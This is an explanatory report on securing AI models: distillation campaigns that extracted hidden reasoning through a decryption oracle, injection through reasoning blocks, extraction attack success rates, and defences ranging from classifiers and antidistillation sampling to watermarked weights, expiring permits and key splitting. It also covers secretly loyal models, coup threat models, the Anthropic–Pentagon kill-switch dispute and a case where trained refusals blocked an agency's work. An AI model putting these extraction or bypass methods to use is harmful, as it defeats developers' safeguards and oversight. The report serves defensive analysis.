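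Published blocks also help a copier avoid detection. Somebody else has already paid for the strong model's work, so the copier only queries the cheap model, and a company that watches for suspicious use of its best model sees nothing. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that recovering 10,000 pieces of reasoning would cost about $720. The same weakness allowed them to read harmful details that appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its answer, and to make another person's model follow instructions hidden in a block.

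The encryption method could have prevented all this, had the companies used one of its standard features. Modern ciphers such as AES in GCM mode can tie a ciphertext to a label that is not itself secret. If r is the reasoning, k the key and a the label, the company sends

C = E_k(r; a),

and decryption fails unless the company supplies exactly the same a again. Panfilov and colleagues recommend a label that includes the user and the conversation, and a hash of everything said so far. Adding the model's name would keep weaker models from reading a stronger one's reasoning. The company has to work out a from the new request. If it simply trusted a label stored in the block, the block would still work anywhere. The other repair is to keep the reasoning on the company's own servers and give the customer only a random reference number, at the cost of more storage.

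All three companies made changes after the researchers told them, and the original attack had stopped working by August. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes how, after OpenAI's first fix, another feature of the same service could still decrypt a block and pass on its contents. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October.

Somebody had used the weakness before the researchers published it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on 30 September, describes attempts that began in early July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson points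 out, published no evidence for this. OpenAI also reported how many attempts were made, but not how many succeeded.

OpenAI correctly stressed that the operators "did not break our encryption". Nobody stole the key, but the key-holder used it for anyone who sent a valid request. Cryptographers call such a service a decryption oracle. Other key-based controls have the same limitation. A hardware security module can unwrap a data key for an intruder who controls an approved server, and the key-holder for a homomorphically encrypted model may decrypt a stolen weight, believing it is an answer. A service that uses its key on request gives requesters some of the key-holder's ability to decrypt. How much it gives them depends on how closely it checks what it is decrypting, for whom and for what purpose.

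Binding the blocks to a conversation does not solve the whole problem either, because the model still receives its reasoning in plaintext within that conversation, and the user can try to persuade the model to repeat it. Protection then depends on the model's training and on filters, which are inexact in the same way as passwords in prompts.

### Defences and what they cost

In October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested copiers were harvesting 90% to 99% less data than before. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", so it does not cover ordinary answers, which every customer still receives.

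Anthropic has stopped customers who opened API accounts after 31 August from editing the earlier part of a conversation with its newest models, and has stopped older models from reading newer models' reasoning. A two-stage classifier, a program trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning, blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

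许 also lists the defence's drawbacks. Some developers had to rewrite their software. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but on a service with 100 million requests a day that could still mean tens of thousands of mistakes daily. Since 24 September customers have had to pay for blocked requests, to discourage repeated attempts, so honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers who would have bought trillions of tokens. A company that doesn't block copiers keeps that revenue, so competition discourages companies from blocking them.

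A 99% reduction may still leave a patient copier with enough examples to train a model. If it applied to all 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February, 160,000 would remain, and training s1 took only 1,000 examples. The reduction would hinder copiers most if they need a large and varied collection to keep up with a model that improves every few months.

OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes a combination of model training, filters and action against groups of accounts. In its internal tests, six AI attackers tried to extract reasoning and changed their approach according to the replies. They had only the information an outside user would have. 日本時事新聞 gives their average success rates:

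| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current answer | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If each attempt succeeds independently, a copier who wants the reasoning behind 1,000 earlier answers needs about 1,850 attempts at a 54.0% success rate and about 500,000 at 0.2%, which would be far more expensive and easier to notice. But attempts are not really independent, because a copier who finds a method that works can reuse it until OpenAI repairs the gap. One success may therefore be worth much more than the 0.2% average implies. The two rates also come from different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new defences.

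OpenAI's filters now check the text that a model sends to outside tools as well as its visible answers, because reasoning could leak there too. The service also discards later reasoning if a customer changes an earlier part of the conversation. Panfilov and colleagues had asked for reasoning to be tied to the conversation before it in this way. However, many legitimate programs shorten old messages to save money, and their models now have to redo the discarded reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answers worse. OpenAI offers its own tool for shortening conversations without losing the reasoning. It did not publish how often its filters block legitimate requests.

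Hiding a model's reasoning from copiers also makes the model harder for customers to supervise. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to see where an automated process went wrong. O'Shei concedes that reasoning is not always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but it is often the first sign of trouble. Customers who see only summaries may notice too late that a model has stopped following instructions.

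Another defence makes the answers worse as training data while keeping them useful to read. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks each token. A model normally picks token v with a probability that depends on its own score for it. The method gives v a weight proportional to

exp(log p(v)/τ + λ·Δ(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's usual probability and τ controls how random its choices are. Δ(v) estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ sets how strongly this counts. The teacher still tends to choose sensible tokens, but leans towards those that would mislead a student.

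In a talk on the method, also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, the speaker described samples on which the teacher was 80% accurate. Students trained on these samples reached about 45% accuracy, compared with 62% normally. The reasoning mostly made sense but contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a story about schoolchildren's pocket money. The speaker expected that copiers could filter these out. A copier could also keep only examples with correct final answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming.

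The three US agencies recommend something similar: companies should subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This avoids making every customer's answers worse, but it depends on suspecting the right people. An honest customer mistaken for a copier would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a customer whose request is blocked can see that and complain.

The agencies also want companies to share information, because copiers spread their requests over several providers. Anthropic similarly points out that if one company defends itself well, copiers can turn to a competitor's less protected model. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* concludes that industry defences are necessary but insufficient and argues for government action. OpenAI and Anthropic also favour stronger export controls on chips. Both have commercial reasons to want foreign competitors restricted, so their claims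 deserve close scrutiny, although their technical results may still be right.

### When the customer runs the model

A developer that sends out a locked model together with its key can no longer see the customer's prompts, so it loses every defence that depends on monitoring traffic. A customer's server that produces 10,000 tokens per second could generate 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each in about 19 days, without any fraudulent accounts. If the customer can also read the scores behind each token, they can train a student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

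Trusted hardware can restore some of the control. As long as the customer has not broken the hardware's security, the approved loader could keep the reasoning and the scores inside the isolated area, count the answers and stop at a limit, and run a classifier on the prompts. But a loader at one customer cannot detect that a hundred other customers are sending variations of the same prompt, and Anthropic says it recognises a campaign by that pattern. To find it, the developer would need reports from its customers' machines, and many of those customers chose to run the model on their own premises so that nobody else would see their prompts.

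## Misuse by those who hold the key or run the system

Besides training a copy on a model's answers, a customer who runs the model can use it for fraud, or for surveillance that the developer forbids, without stealing anything. The three relevant parties start with different powers. The host is a cloud company that runs the machine but has no key. The customer has a licence to use the model. The insider works for the developer and can approve the release of the key.

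The table assumes that trusted hardware works as intended, that the key goes only to an approved program, and that the insider can approve programs without anyone else's consent.

| Action | Host without the key | Licensed customer | Insider who approves release | Anyone with plaintext weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | No | Yes, in the approved program | Yes | Yes, anywhere |
| Stop it | Yes, by switching off the machine | Yes, their own copy | Can refuse new starts and renewals | Only their own copy |
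| Copy usable weights | No, only ciphertext | No, only ciphertext | Yes, by approving a program that exports them | Yes |
| Inspect the weights | No | No | Yes, in the same way | Yes |
| Fine-tune | No | Only if the program allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Remove safeguards | No | No, though prompts may get round them | Yes, by approving a program without them | Yes |
| Delete the model | Only the copy on that machine | Only their own copy | Every encrypted copy, if they can also erase all the keys | Only their own copy |

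What the customer can do depends on how the developer delivers the key. If the developer emails it, the customer can decrypt the file and do everything in the last column. The insider can already do nearly all of it. A key protects against the insider only slightly better than the same approval rules applied directly to the weights.

### Permission to run and permission to use

A key controls whether a model runs, but not what people use it for. Suppose an insurer licenses a model to summarise medical claims. The key decrypts the weights when the server starts, before anyone types a request, and the insurer could then use the same model to write fraudulent emails to the patients.

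To limit how the customer uses the model, the developer must release the key only to an approved program that checks each request. The program can check the wording of a request but not its purpose. For example, a detective with a warrant and a stalker might both ask which phones were near an address on Tuesday night. A customer can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. The developer may never learn of the misuse, because in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* the customer chooses the approved users and how long to keep records, and the model provider has no access to operational logs.

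### The LLaMA leak

Meta's language model LLaMA is the best-known case of weights leaking after a limited release. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced versions with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights only to researchers it had approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with each other. Somebody else then proposed adding the link to Meta's page for the model on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those on private computers.

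Meta has not publicly identified the source. It was most likely an approved researcher or someone with access to a researcher's machine, since these people already had the files.

Encrypting the files would probably not have prevented the leak. The researchers needed working weights for their experiments, so they would have decrypted them soon after downloading. The leaker could then have posted the plaintext, or the ciphertext with its key. The four versions came to about 235 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so having to share a 32-byte key as well would hardly have deterred the leaker. Encryption would have helped only if the leaker had the files but no authorised access, for example after finding an unprotected download address.

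Trusted hardware would have been a bigger obstacle, but it would also have made the release less useful. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer got the smallest version running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford fine-tuned it to follow instructions for less than $600. A program that kept the weights hidden would have ruled out the laptop version, and the Stanford researchers would have needed Meta's permission in advance.

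### Tracing a leak to a customer

Giving each customer a different key can limit the damage from a leak and help to trace it. The easier method is to encrypt the weights once with a data key and wrap that key separately for each customer. But every customer's machine then unwraps the same data key, so if one customer extracts and publishes it, the key opens every customer's file and can't be traced to the customer who leaked it. It is safer to encrypt the whole file separately for each customer with a new key, because a published key then opens only one customer's file and can be traced to that customer.

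Pay-television companies had a similar problem with pirate decoders. In 1994 Chor, Fiat and Naor proposed "traitor tracing", which gives subscribers different keys for the same broadcast so that investigators can use the keys inside a pirate decoder to identify who supplied them. This does not identify a subscriber who shares a recording of the decrypted film. Similarly, giving customers different keys for the same model does not identify one who publishes the decrypted weights.

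To trace plaintext, the developer has to give each customer slightly different weights. For customer i, it can add ε·r_ij to each weight w_j, where ε is tiny and r_ij is +1 or −1 according to a secret random pattern. If a copy with weights w′_j turns up online, the developer calculates, for every customer,

c_i = the average over all j of (w′_j − w_j) · r_ij.

The result is close to ε for the customer whose copy leaked and close to zero for the others. Suppose the leaker tries to hide the mark by adding random noise 100 times as large as ε. Averaged over a billion weights, the noise typically contributes about

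100ε / √1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.003ε,

so the mark is still obvious. Ten customers who averaged their copies would each leave a mark of about 0.1ε, which is also easy to detect. Reordering the network's units makes the comparison harder, because the developer first has to match the units up again. Distillation removes the mark altogether.

A match shows whose copy leaked but not who leaked it, since an honest customer may have been hacked. Tracing also cannot recover the weights, so its main value is to deter customers who have something to lose if the developer identifies them.

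### Expiry and revocation

The developer can also make a customer's permission expire. For example, the approved program might have to fetch a new permit every 24 hours and erase the weights from memory if it does not get one. If the developer withdraws permission, the model then stops within a day. To prevent the customer from reusing an old permit, the program has to send a new random number with each request and check that the signed reply contains it. The program also needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back.

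A shorter permit stops misuse sooner but makes honest customers more dependent on the network. With a one-hour permit, any connection failure longer than an hour stops the model.

Revocation fails once somebody has copied the plaintext weights, because they can run them with an ordinary program that never asks for a permit.

### Splitting a key among several people

If one employee can use the master key alone, a thief needs to bribe or threaten only that employee. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key among several people so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

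Suppose the secret is 7, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The developer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms the polynomial

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The secret is f(0). Each person receives the value at a different point:

| Person (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
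| Share f(x) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Three points are enough to determine a polynomial of this kind. Persons 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1:

3·1 − 3·10 + 1·1 = −26, which is 7 (mod 11).

Persons 2, 4 and 5 need the multipliers 7, 6 and 10:

7·10 + 6·7 + 10·6 = 172, which is also 7 (mod 11).

The multipliers depend only on who takes part, so they can be public. Two people learn nothing about the secret by pooling their shares. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one polynomial of this form passes through their two points, so all eleven remain equally likely. The arithmetic is the same for a 256-bit key, with a prime larger than 2^256 in place of 11.

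Splitting the key into shares protects it only while nobody is using it. To decrypt anything, three people have to send their shares to one machine, which calculates the key. Whoever controls that machine can keep the key and never has to ask the others again. The machine that generated the key and handed out the shares could also have kept a copy.

Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Take ElGamal, a public-key method, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The private key is again 7, and the public key is 2^7 = 13. To encrypt a data key of 10, the developer picks a random number, say 5, and stores

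A = 2^5 = 9 and B = 10 · 13^5 = 17 (mod 23).

Someone with the private key would calculate A^7 = 4 and divide B by it. Dividing 17 by 4 modulo 23 means finding the number that gives 17 when multiplied by 4. That number is 10, because 40 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23.

With the private key split as before, each of the first three people raises A to the power of their own share and sends the result. They send 9^1 = 9, 9^10 = 18 and 9^1 = 9. The receiving machine combines these with the same multipliers, now as powers:

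9^3 · 18^(−3) · 9^1 = 4 (mod 23).

It can now recover the data key without anyone having calculated the private key, which remains split for the next request. (Shares modulo 11 work here because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23.)

The receiving machine still gets the data key, which gives it access to the weights. It should therefore run the approved program in an isolated area, and each participant should check the machine's attestation before replying. A large quantum computer would also break ElGamal, so a developer would need a post-quantum replacement.

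### Approval by several people

Most companies use a simpler method, in which a service holds the whole key and its software releases it only after enough people approve. In 2025 Anthropic published a rule of this kind, which requires a second person to approve access to weights. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including weights, needed approval from more than one party. But an administrator who can rewrite the software's rules can bypass them alone, which no single person can do with a threshold scheme.

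Either method works only if the approvers are independent of each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five people has a 1% chance of being corrupt. If any one of them can release the key alone, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 5%. If the release takes three of them, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about one in 100,000. That estimate doesn't hold if all five report to an executive who can order them to approve.

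*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argued that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power. Past coup attempts needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom AI systems might replace. The paper raised concerns about heads of AI companies as well as heads of state, and about models secretly trained to be loyal to one person. The likelihood of such a coup is uncertain because it depends on AI abilities and military uses that may not come about, and on nobody else having comparable systems.

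Rules that cover only access to weights leave a gap, because a chief executive can tell staff to run the model on the company's own servers with its safeguards off, without copying the weights or seeing the key. To prevent this, the company would have to require approval for unusual internal uses too, and give some approvers a way to refuse without losing their jobs.

Giving shares of the key to outsiders, such as an auditor or another institution, would make the approvers more independent but would also give those outsiders power over the company. If three of five people must approve the key's release, any three can together misuse the key or block its use. Requiring four makes misuse harder but lets any two block the key's use.

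### The developer as a risk to the operator

Conversely, operators worry that a developer that can stop a model when somebody misuses it could also stop it while a hospital or an army depends on it. This fear was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

The department had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. In early March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. In a supporting memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during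 military operations.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) examined Anthropic's technical control over its deployed models. Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" them or see the department's prompts. The models did not change on their own, and to update one, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers tested before approving. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the system could not intervene. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

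Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, but the government did not rebut it and backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. On 27 August the court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

The same order describes a form of control that doesn't require access. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Nothing suggested malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals trained into a model stay with it wherever it runs, and an operator who can't fine-tune the weights must accept them or ask the developer for another version.

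Anthropic lost a separate case over a second designation, which the department had made under a broader 2018 law. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive.

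So the majority was concerned with control over future versions, not over the copies already running. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had signalled this in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him telling the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and consider that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer said that the main issue was trust and that there was a real prospect Anthropic would add new restrictions.

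The majority was right that a customer who wants better models depends on whoever trains them, but this is true of every AI supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She had said at the hearing that the department had failed to support its claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sided with the department after the California decision, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a fair reason to choose another supplier but a much weaker reason to call the vendor a security threat, especially since Anthropic had offered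 to help the department switch.

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different definitions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had appeared by early December, and the September ruling remained in force.

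If Anthropic had required its models to fetch a daily permit, it would have had the kill switch that Michael feared. It could have enforced its restrictions by refusing to renew the permit, but it could also have stopped a military system within a day for any other reason. An operator with that much at stake is unlikely to accept this arrangement, and without it a developer has only its contract to enforce its restrictions.

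As a compromise, the developer, the operator and an independent arbiter could each hold a share of the key that signs the permits, and any two of them would be needed to issue each new permit. This would prevent the developer from stopping the model alone and the operator from keeping it running alone after a serious breach. The permits would have to last longer than the arbiter takes to decide, so misuse could continue until the current permit expired. A military customer might also refuse to let any outsider decide.

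The operator also has to check the approved program, because it comes from the developer. NVIDIA warns that its hardware offers no protection against a malicious software image supplied by the model provider. A program with a hidden instruction to stop on a certain date would pass attestation if its measurement was on the approved list. The operator can look for such an instruction with the same source reviews and reproducible builds that protect the developer against a flawed loader.
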